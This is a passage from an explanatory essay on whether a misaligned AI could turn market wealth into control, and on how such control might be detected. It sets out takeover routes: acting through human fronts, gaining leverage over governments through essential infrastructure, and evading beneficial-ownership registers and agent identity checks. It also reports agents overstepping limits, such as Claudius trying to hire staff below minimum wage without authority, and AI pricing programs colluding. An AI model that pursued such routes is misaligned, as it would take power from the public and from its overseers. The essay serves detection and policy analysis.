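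In 2018 Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, extended the idea, arguing that software could lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. LoPucki called such companies algorithmic entities. If one country banned them, they could move to another, and governments compete for company registration fees. LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because they have no human controllers who could be imprisoned.

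Even without the threat of prison, courts can keep a company in line by seizing its money, and banks can do so by closing its account. Banks normally have to find out which people control a company before they open an account for it. An AI might find it easier to use an ordinary company whose human owner followed the AI's suggestions, for pay or because its advice had been good. The AI would then depend on the owner, who could legally dismiss it or keep the profits.

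Cryptocurrency lets an AI control money without a bank or a company. Any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media. Fans later sent it a joke currency that it had promoted, and its holdings were soon worth over $1 million on paper. But the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. Truth Terminal attracted the money without running a business, because people found it interesting.

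Agents can also pay one another automatically, for example through x402, a method that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. Suppose an agent planning a delivery requests a weather forecast from a forecasting service. The service's server replies with a price of one cent and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment with its key and repeats the request, and the server checks the payment and sends the forecast. Neither side needs to open an account with the other, and the exchange can take a few seconds. This makes it practical to buy things that cost too little to justify a contract or a card payment, and so reduces the costs that Coase thought explained why firms exist.

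In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where AI agents can pay one another for services. For example, an agent that is good at writing could pay another to check its figures, and neither agent's owner would have to approve the purchase. But the agents aren't financially independent, because people still fund their wallets and can usually withdraw the money.

An agent with sole control of its key would be in a stronger position. A court might decide that the money belonged to whoever had set the agent up, but that person couldn't spend it without the key. However, most payments of this kind use stablecoins, digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars, and the largest of those companies can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. An AI could avoid this by holding bitcoin, but bitcoin's value swings widely.

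Agents can use ordinary money too. Each business in the Make Me a Million test had an American bank account and a debit card. In September 2026, Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that gives agents banking, email and a phone so that other people can hand over a business to an agent. For now, it is open only to people on a waiting list.

### Hiring

Claudius first tried to hire someone after an employee reported thefts from its fridge. It asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating pay. Its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. It gave up when another employee pointed this out.

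By 2026, agents were choosing staff for real jobs. Mona advertised on LinkedIn for café staff, and Luna picked the assistants for its shop. But Andon Labs is the shop workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment. In Coase's terms, the assistants have agreed to take directions from Andon Labs, which lets Luna give some of those directions. One assistant told a reporter "It's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, because that would leave the shop unattended.

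Luna was a lenient manager. One employee came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs' co-founder thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

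RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, was designed to let AI agents hire people directly. Agents can post jobs without a browser, either through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February. They used the site's account identifiers, which depend on how each account connects, to find that 52 listings had come through the API, 47 through MCP and the other 204 through the website. So 99 listings, or 32.7%, came through channels meant for programs. After the site's first week, the share was 24.3%.

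*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later study in which the researcher Iman YeckehZaare examined 779 listings and found that 72 of them, or about 9%, were labelled as posted by an AI agent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 32.7%, because Mehta and Deshkumar classified listings by how they reached the site, while YeckehZaare relied on the site's description of whoever had posted them.

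Mehta and Deshkumar recorded the labels too, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

| Label on the listing | February 2026 | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |
| AI agent | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Anything else | 3 (1%) | 31 (4%) |
| Total | 303 | 779 |

In February, all 99 listings posted through the API or MCP were labelled "human". Judged by these labels, the share of listings from agents rose from zero to 9% instead of falling. Agents may have posted more jobs, or more of their jobs may have been labelled correctly. Users or the site assign the labels, and YeckehZaare warns that nobody can verify them from public data.

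Neither measure shows whether a person or an AI decided to post the job. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation and found, for example, that one account had posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Few people type that fast, but a person could easily write a program to post a list of jobs. An agent could also use the ordinary website, and then it wouldn't be among the 99. The 32.7% figure is therefore a lower bound on automated posting, as Mehta and Deshkumar say, but not on hiring decisions by AI.

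RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from people who run or use agents. In October, somebody stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read, in Hungarian and English, "An AI hired me for this job," but the $70 offer came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site.

The site has attracted far more workers than work. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, but people had filled fewer than 3% of the places on offer in the February listings. The median pay was $25. Some jobs, posted through both the website and the channels for programs, sought help with fraud or other abuse. Workers could see the task but often not its purpose or whether a person was behind it. They could therefore help an AI with a plan they would have refused to join if they had understood it. Human criminals can exploit workers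 in the same way, though an AI could post many more jobs at once.

The closest case of an AI hiring people on its own initiative may be an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a programming assistant, which posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that an assistant like this could hand work to people without its user knowing, but they couldn't rule out that a person was directing it. Even if no one told it to post the jobs, it was probably trying to finish a task its user had set.

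Nearly all the other agents also worked for people who had set them up, funded them and told them what to do. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, employed its staff and covered its losses. A misaligned AI trying to build wealth for itself would have to find someone else to do those things, or persuade people like these to keep doing them after its goals had diverged from theirs.

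## Whether wealth can be turned into control

An AI that overcame the problems of Andon Labs' shops and grew rich could buy anything people were willing to sell. To control a society, it would also have to get some people to do things they didn't want to do and stop governments from taking its money. Rich people and companies have tried several ways of turning money into this kind of power.

### What a fortune can buy besides goods

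The cheapest way to turn wealth into control may be to own something that others can't do without. Suppose a factory makes $10 million worth of chips a day and uses $50,000 worth of a chemical that only one firm produces. Whoever owns that firm can stop the factory by withholding a product worth half a percent of the factory's output. But this power lasts only until the factory finds another supplier. The first threat will probably prompt somebody to start building a rival plant, and if that takes six months, the owner has about six months to get what it wants.

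Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects AI to become an input of this kind. One AI system could do many kinds of mental work anywhere in the world, so a few companies might supply much of the world's cognitive labour. They could do as much damage to a country as a national strike by cutting off its access. Carvalho calls this a tail risk and accepts that it depends on how hard the leading models are to catch up with. The companies would control access, so a misaligned AI could use this threat only if it controlled one of them.

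Lending is another way to turn wealth into control. A lender usually has a claim on the borrower's property and often a say in how the borrower behaves until the debt is repaid. A government that has to borrow every month can't easily ignore its largest lender. But a lender can't repossess a country if its government stops paying. The government will struggle to borrow again, but the lender may lose the money, so an AI with most of its fortune in one country's bonds would depend on that government too.

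A rich AI could also hire engineers, lawyers and armed guards. But as Coase explained, a wage buys obedience only within limits, and most of these employees would presumably quit if the AI told them to fight the police. Robots wouldn't quit, but the AI would first need enough of them.

Political influence can cost much less than ownership. A rule that costs each of 340 million Americans $3 a year could be worth about $1 billion to the company that benefits. The company will lobby hard for the rule, while few citizens will hear of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that US policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. The evidence is fairly weak because rich and average Americans agree on many issues, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes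 counted.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry about companies whose AI systems choose what people read in search results and summaries. A misaligned AI in that position could try to change voters' minds directly, without paying a lobbyist.

### A trading company that came to rule

The East India Company used most of these methods. It received a royal charter in 1600 and spent well over a century mainly as a trader. According to the National Army Museum, its armies were at first only a handful of guards at its trading posts. They began to grow in the 1740s, as Britain and France extended their rivalry to India.

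In 1757, the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after secretly agreeing to put one of his generals on the throne. In 1764, about 7,000 of its troops defeated nearly 40,000 at Buxar. The following year, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then pay its soldiers from taxes instead of trade earnings, and they conquered more land for it to tax.

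The Company hired most of these soldiers in India. After a reorganisation in 1796, it had about 57,000 Indian troops and 13,000 British ones. It also took territory in place of debts. Indian rulers agreed to pay for Company troops stationed on their land, and the ruler of Awadh, who couldn't keep up with the payments, had to give up about half his territory in 1801. By then only the Marathas could still match the Company (Pemble, 2009, *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War*), and it defeated them in the war of 1803–05. The Company eventually employed more than 250,000 men, according to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*.

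An AI with enough money might also hire local people to fight for it, but it would lack two of the East India Company's advantages. The British government allowed the Company to keep an army and to hire regiments of the British Army. The Company was also expanding while the Mughal empire was breaking up, so it could fight Indian rulers one at a time and ally with some against others. A modern government that found 7,000 armed men working for an AI would probably disband them.

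The East India Company never escaped the control of its own government. After a series of financial crises, Britain bailed it out, interfered more in its affairs and took away its trading monopolies. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the next year the Crown took over its territory and troops. An AI might avoid a rebellion by using robots as soldiers, but it would still need to build them without anyone stopping it.

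The Company is also only partly an example of control through markets. Trade paid for its first soldiers, but the Company gained Bengal by fighting. It is a better precedent for an AI that trades until it can seize control than for one that buys control outright.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

A person can control a company while owning only a small share of it. One way is to stack companies. Someone who owns 51% of a firm that owns 51% of a second firm, which in turn owns 51% of a third, can outvote everyone else at all three but has a claim on only about 13% of the third firm's profits (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51).

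Another way is to create shares with different voting power. Anthropic did this in the filing it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share. The single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no claim on profits. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, and issuing new stock can't dilute its vote.

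The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, so the seven together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stock, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and control of 50.1% of those votes. If they gave away 98% instead, they would own about 0.2% of the company and have the same control.

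This power has limits. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. One other share, held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

Anthropic also depends on other companies for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but they can still influence Anthropic as suppliers of computing power.

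Such structures are becoming common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. An AI that founded a company, or whose advice the founders followed, could use such a structure to sell most of the shares and still decide what the company did.

But the same structure would stop an AI from buying control, because even if it bought every Class A share in Anthropic, it would have only 49.9% of the vote. The exception is when most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes split the way the Class A votes do. An AI with 60% of the Class A votes would then have 60% of the total, so it would gain from setting the founders against one another.

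### Whether a few firms are taking over

If AI tends to make large firms larger, a misaligned AI might need to control only a few of them. Market concentration, the share of a market held by its few largest firms, has probably been rising in the US for decades, though economists dispute how much and why.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used US census data from 1982 to 2012 to measure how much of each industry's sales went to its four largest firms. The average share rose in all six broad sectors they studied. They think customers have become better at finding the best offer, so more sales go to the most productive firms, which they call superstars. They doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main cause, because Europe enforced its rules more aggressively but saw similar trends, and because productivity grew faster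 in the industries that became more concentrated.

They also found that leading firms had become more specialised. In 1982, the largest firm in an industry operated on average in 13 other industries, but by 2012 it operated in fewer than nine. Companies like Amazon, which dominate several industries, were the exception. This is some evidence against a trend toward one owner of everything, though it predates modern AI.

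*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average US markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more, so if one more chair costs $100 to make, its price would have risen from $121 to $161. The median firm's markup didn't change, so the increase came from firms whose markups were already high.

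Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, tried to reproduce this result and found that the original code had dropped 27% of the observations, which the article did not disclose. Most of the dropped observations were from firms that don't report overheads separately, and these firms tended to have lower markups. With all the data included except finance, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016.

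They left out finance because the data count the interest a lender receives as sales but usually don't count the interest it pays as a cost. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016. De Loecker and his co-authors replied that a few drug companies had distorted the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry, and the results barely changed.

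The 61% figure therefore isn't safe to rely on, but both sides find that sales have moved toward firms with high markups. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a newer review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, attributes much of the overall rise in markups to this shift. Benkard and colleagues find the same shift, but also that the average firm's own markup fell.

Other economists question whether rising concentration means less competition. Shapiro and Yurukoglu's *Trends in Competition in the United States* (2024) argues that many of the changes probably reflect competition at work. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that concentration looks lower when researchers count imports or define markets more narrowly. The Sling, a website on competition policy, objects that Shapiro and Yurukoglu's standards of evidence could never show a rise in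 concentration. It cites the two companies that provide ride-sharing and the three card networks that account for nearly all US credit cards.

Both sides could be right, as shown by an example adapted from *The Skeptical View in Favor of an Antitrust Push* (2018), which draws on Carl Shapiro. In 100 towns, there are ten independent restaurants each. The four largest owners have four of the 1,000 restaurants, or 0.4%. Then four national chains each replace one restaurant in every town. The top four now own 40% of all restaurants, but diners in each town still choose among ten competing restaurants.

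Economists mostly study concentration to find out whether customers are paying too much. In this case they may not be, but four head offices now decide how 400 restaurants hire, buy and cook. An AI that ran those offices would have much more influence than before, even if it never overcharged anyone. National concentration figures can be a misleading guide to prices, but they are more useful for judging how few decision-makers an AI would have to control.

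Some US industries have become much more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model predicts that AI will favour central ownership, report that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the top four's share has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. The ten largest US companies account for about 38% of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. Companies that invested heavily in information technology grew more, mainly in sales rather than staff. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

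*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect a larger effect. Human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and need supervision. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers could in theory design them not to shirk. If each job an agent did also produced data that improved every other agent in the firm, costs would fall as the firm grew, and the largest firm would have the lowest costs. This is still a prediction, and the shops that agents run today suggest that the agents need a lot of supervision.

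### How long it would take to own half of everything

An AI that earned more on its wealth than everyone else did would own a growing share of the world. Suppose it starts with 0.01% of the world's wealth, and everyone else's wealth grows by 5% a year. If its own assets grow at a rate g, it will own half of everything after n years, where

n = ln(9,999) / ln((1 + g) / 1.05).

The 9,999 is the ratio of everyone else's starting assets to the AI's. If the AI's assets grow 30% a year, n is about 43 years. If they double every year, n is about 14 years.

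| Years | AI's share if its assets grow 30% a year | AI's share if its assets double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 5.9% |
| 14 | 0.2% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 98% |
| 30 | 5.7% | over 99% |
| 43 | 49% | over 99% |

In the faster case, the AI owns less than 1% of the world's wealth for the first seven of those 14 years, so someone who looked only at that share would see little cause for concern during that period.

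The starting point of 0.01% of the world's wealth is already a huge fortune, $50 billion if the world's wealth is about $500 trillion. Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, started with $100,000 and lost money. If it had doubled its money every year, it would have needed 19 years to reach $50 billion.

The growth rates required are also very high. Warren Buffett's company grew by an average of about 20% a year over six decades, and at that rate the AI would need 69 years. Young companies can grow much faster for a while. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months, which would more than quadruple it in a year if it continued. But an AI that owned half the world's wealth couldn't grow by 30% a year without either an enormous expansion of production or large losses for other people, who would then have more reason to resist. If everyone else's wealth still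 grew by 5% a year, the world's total would have to grow by 17.5%.

Half of the world's wealth isn't a threshold for control. The owner of one essential input might have great power with far less wealth, while an AI with 60% might have little power if governments could still confiscate its assets.

### What could hold a rich AI back

Rivals would slow the AI down most. The 43-year figure holds only if nobody else learns to earn 30%. If competitors used similar AI to make everyone else's wealth grow at 25%, the AI would need about 235 years to own half of everything. This protection would weaken if the rivals stopped competing. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and market studies in which pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. They also suggest that a company selling the same AI agent to several competitors could use it to help them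 collude.

An AI would also find it hard to buy many things quickly. Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $50, but only a million change hands each day. To buy half of them in a week, the AI would have to offer more than $50 to persuade people who didn't want to sell at that price. If it paid $70 on average, it would spend $3.5 billion on shares that had been worth $2.5 billion. Selling a large stake quickly would push the price down in the same way, so a fortune on paper can be worth much less when its owner needs cash quickly. The AI could reduce both costs by trading slowly, but this would also slow its growth.

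Antitrust law could stop some purchases. Governments can block mergers and break up companies that dominate a market. But regulators mostly apply this law to one market at a time, and the index they use measures concentration within a single market. An AI that owned 5% of the firms in every industry might never dominate any market, even though it owned 5% of the economy.

Taxes apply more broadly. A tax that took half of the AI's gains each year would cut its growth from 30% to 15% and lengthen the wait from 43 years to about 101. For an AI whose assets doubled every year, the same tax would lengthen the wait only from 14 years to about 26. Taxing gains would therefore delay a very successful AI but not stop it. A heavy enough tax on its wealth could stop its share from growing, but governments would have to find the assets first, and other countries might offer lower taxes.

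The AI would still depend on governments to enforce its property rights in all these holdings, but it could make confiscation dangerous. If its companies paid a third of a country's taxes and ran its power grid, a government that seized them would risk blackouts and a budget crisis, especially if nobody else knew how to run the grid. The AI might use that threat to bargain for laws that made seizure even harder. Governments could act with much less disruption while they could still replace what the AI supplied.

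## How control gained through markets could be detected

A government would have to notice an AI early to restrain it before confiscating its assets became too costly. The AI's share of the world's wealth would give little warning, because even a fortune that doubled every year would look small for the first half of the time it spent growing.

Other clues would depend on how AI was gaining control. Suppose ten steelmakers stop supplying a country's shipyards in the same month. One AI might have bought all ten through fronts (companies or accounts that act for someone whose name isn't on them). Ten AIs with different owners might have acted together. Or each company's AI might have concluded on its own that carmakers pay better, with no common aim.

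| What is happening | What it leaves behind | Where it might show up | Where it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI buys through many fronts | Money and instructions that lead back to one source | Bank checks, ownership registers | Market-share figures |
| Many AIs act in concert | Prices, bids or refusals that move together | Price records, antitrust investigations | Ownership registers, because the owners really are separate |
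| Decisions shift to AI with no common aim | Less income and fewer decisions for people | National statistics, surveys of companies | Bank checks, antitrust investigations |

### What market shares leave out

Antitrust authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of a market and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten firms with 10% each score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 55% and nine at 5% scores 3,250. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

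The index treats every firm as a separate decision-maker. If one AI directs all ten steelmakers, the market has a single decision-maker and should score 10,000, but the calculation still gives 1,000. If the AI directs only four of the ten, the score should be 2,200 (40² plus 6 × 10²), well above the American threshold.

Economists have a modified index that counts firms as partly joined if they share owners. They developed it for cases such as investment funds with stakes in several rival companies. It would correct the steel figure, but only for someone who already knew who controlled the ten firms. Both versions of the index also measure one market at a time, so a company with 5% of every market would add only 25 points to each market's score.

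Merger reviews have a similar limit, because they start with a purchase. If ten independent owners all follow the same AI's advice, there is no purchase to review.

### Who is behind a company

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else's name is on the papers. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes a beneficial owner as an individual who has at least 25% of the shares, votes or other ownership interests, or who controls the company in some other way. Many governments keep registers of beneficial owners. In 2018, the organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to find that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agriculture company.

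Investigators could look for a hidden AI by checking whether the same few people own or control many companies that seem unconnected. But ownership registers list only people, so if a company's owner does whatever an AI suggests, the register will correctly name the owner and show no sign of the AI.

These registers have also become harder for outsiders to use. A 2018 law required EU countries to open them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this violated owners' rights to privacy and data protection. At least eight countries then suspended public access. A newer directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and academics who work on money laundering, or people who may do business with a company on the register.

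Countries had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the detailed rules, and 18 of the 27 hadn't reported doing so in full. The European Commission sent them formal notices in September. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) checked what they had done by 25 November. Austria had new rules in force, and Greece had passed a law but hadn't yet started giving access under it. He found no new step by eleven of the 18. In another case, the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require the disclosure of every shareholder (Stinga and Zachariou, 2026, *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*).

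Police, financial investigators and banks don't depend on public access, so these rulings mostly affect outsiders. That is still a loss, because outsiders made the Czech discovery, and officials may be slow to investigate companies their own government relies on.

The United States has largely given up its register of company owners. From January 2024, it required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. After lawsuits and a change of policy, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered in the US must still report, and only their non-US owners. Once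 the deletion is complete, investigators will need another source to find out who owns a Delaware steelmaker.

### Checks on customers and payments

A company's bank records could help show who controls it. US banks must still identify the people behind a company when it opens an account. Under a February 2026 order, they need to check again only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information or if their own risk procedures call for it. A bank that accurately recorded who controlled a company in 2026 might therefore not know who controls it in 2029. In the EU, the new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has finalised three sets of standards for the private sector, and the main regulation on customer checks applies from July 2027.

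Banks also monitor payments. Suppose 40 companies with no obvious connection each receive their first money from the same account, then all buy shares in power companies within a week. A bank that held the accounts could notice this and report it to the authorities. The pattern would suggest a common buyer but wouldn't show whether the buyer was an AI, since a billionaire buying in secret would leave the same trail. Investigators wouldn't need to know which it was before acting, because anyone secretly buying up a country's power supply is worth investigating.

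Payment companies are trying to identify the software making a payment as well as the customer. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, *'Know your agent'*, 2026). In September 2026, the payments company Ant International began working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared way to recognise trusted agents. In November, Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and others were still running pilots, according to Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026).

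*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes how a business could run such checks. The business would verify the digital signature of whoever operates the agent, then check that the customer had allowed this exact action and hadn't withdrawn permission. Finally, it would apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the customer to confirm anything unusual.

Loosemore stresses that this isn't a detector. Some agents sign their messages, but others work through a customer's own browser and can look just like the customer. A business would know as little about these agents as RentAHuman's users know about who really posted a job. Spending caps would still apply to them, so the caps are more dependable than the identity check. Even a perfect identity check would show who ran an agent, not what the agent was trying to achieve, so a misaligned AI with a valid signature and a respectable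 operator could pass it.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield and Koh point out that markets already depend on legal identity. American companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames over 2,000 years ago partly to tax people. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh found that AI agents had no equivalent system and would need one.

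One proposal for holding agents accountable is a law requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for whatever it does. The register would link agents to their owners for investigators, but courts are reluctant to punish people for things they couldn't foresee or prevent. Another proposal is to make an agent a legal person with assets of its own, which a court could seize. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have property for other reasons, but it would also help with detection, because officials could count the wealth that AIs held openly. That wealth is hard to count while all of it is in the names of people and companies.

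In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, as CBS News reported in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), adds that the Federal Trade Commission would set identity and security standards, approved auditors would check the companies that supply agents, and each agent would be linked to its human operator's identity. The proposal was then a discussion draft, meant mainly to protect consumers who use agents on large online platforms.

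The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, comes closer to the problem of a misaligned AI. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks. In August, an intelligence official said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

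A voluntary register would mostly attract agents whose owners had nothing to hide. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) mentions the stronger option of making it illegal to do business with an unregistered agent. Every supplier would then have a reason to ask who it was dealing with.

### A separate market for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and most of their co-authors work at Google DeepMind. Their main proposal is more ambitious. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, and "permeability" for how much events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. If agents join existing markets, the boundary is fully permeable. Governments and companies could make it less permeable, for example by giving agents their own currency.

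Suppose agents could use this currency to buy computing time and data from one another, but had to go through a supervised exchange to get dollars. An AI that had earned a fortune from other AIs couldn't spend it on steelmakers without first converting it at the exchange. Officials there could see how much money was leaving the agent economy, ask what it was for and set a limit.

Tomašev and colleagues want a boundary mainly to stop a crash among agents from spreading. In 2010, automated trading probably worsened a "flash crash" that wiped roughly $1 trillion off share values in about 15 minutes. They don't propose sealing agents off completely, because they say agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be useful. Every useful agent would therefore need some way across the boundary.

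Getting everyone to use a separated market is the harder problem. Each company gains by letting its agents trade freely, and no single company or country controls how permeable the whole system is. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading by default for a vast, unplanned agent economy with few barriers. Their separated market is a research proposal that no law requires, and agents can already pay one another in stablecoins. A boundary would be much easier to set up before companies come to rely on such payments.

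### Ten fronts among a million accounts

Even an accurate test for AI fronts would mostly flag innocent companies, because fronts would be rare. Suppose an AI secretly controls ten of a million company accounts, and a test catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. The test finds nine fronts but also flags about 10,000 ordinary companies, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If each flag took a day to investigate, one person working 220 days a year would need about 45 years to check them all.

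A second test would help if it used different evidence. With the same error rates, it would reduce the flagged accounts to about eight fronts and 100 ordinary companies, or about one front in every 13 accounts. It would help much less if both tests looked for signs of automation, such as payments at all hours, because the same ordinary companies would fail both. Many of them use software to pay their bills.

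Testing fewer companies might work better. Suppose 2,000 companies own the power stations, chip factories and other things a country can't do without, and five of the ten fronts are among them. The original test would flag four or five fronts and about 20 ordinary companies, so roughly one flag in five would be correct. The narrower search would miss the other five fronts, but all ten have the same controller, so finding one could lead investigators to the rest.

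The 90% is also a made-up figure, and nobody could replace it with a measured one today. Banks can estimate how often a fraud test works from records of many past frauds, but no one has comparable records of companies secretly run by a misaligned AI.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Even after finding that ten steelmakers had unconnected owners, investigators might suspect that the companies' AIs were coordinating. Most of the evidence on how AIs could do this comes from experiments on prices.

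In the best-known experiment, which Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published in 2020, simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program started knowing nothing about the market. It tried prices at random, recorded the profit each one earned given the previous round's prices, and gradually settled on the most profitable ones. The programs couldn't send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

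The programs learned to keep prices high anyway. On a scale where 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, they reached about 85% on average when two competed, 64% when three did and 56% when four did. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both prices rose again over the next several rounds. The rival's cuts amounted to a punishment for undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

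Those programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made the result less worrying for real markets. Language models are much quicker. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. They told the models to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level. Prices rose less when the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more. Newer models have gone further, forming price cartels in Andon Labs' vending simulation.

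A study of German petrol stations suggests that outsiders can detect pricing software's influence on a market from prices alone. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. Stations with no local rival had no such increase, which makes it less likely that the software was simply better at setting prices. But the software became widely available in 2017 and the study appeared in a journal in 2024, so this method may be too slow to serve as a warning.

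High prices also don't show that the programs shared an aim. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that learning programs may collude because they stop trying alternatives too soon. Antitrust law mainly forbids agreements between competitors, so if each program just responds to its rivals' prices, an authority might find clear evidence of harm to customers but no agreement to prosecute.

The ten steelmakers are a harder case because they stopped selling to shipyards but may not have changed their prices. If all ten used the same AI model, the copies might have reached the same decision separately. Investigators could test this by running a fresh copy on each company's records, with no contact between the copies. If most of the fresh copies also chose to stop supplying shipyards, the companies' AIs didn't need to coordinate. Investigators would then have to find out why the model made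 that choice. It could be a sensible response to steel prices, a shared mistake, or the result of a goal that the model's developers never intended.

### How much people still decide

Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting gradual disempowerment by tracking how much influence people have in the economy, culture and government, since there would be no hidden owner or secret agreement to find. Their economic measures include labour's and AI's shares of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AIs spend without supervision. They also propose measuring how much popular writing and entertainment people still create, and using the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. They don't give current values for these measures.

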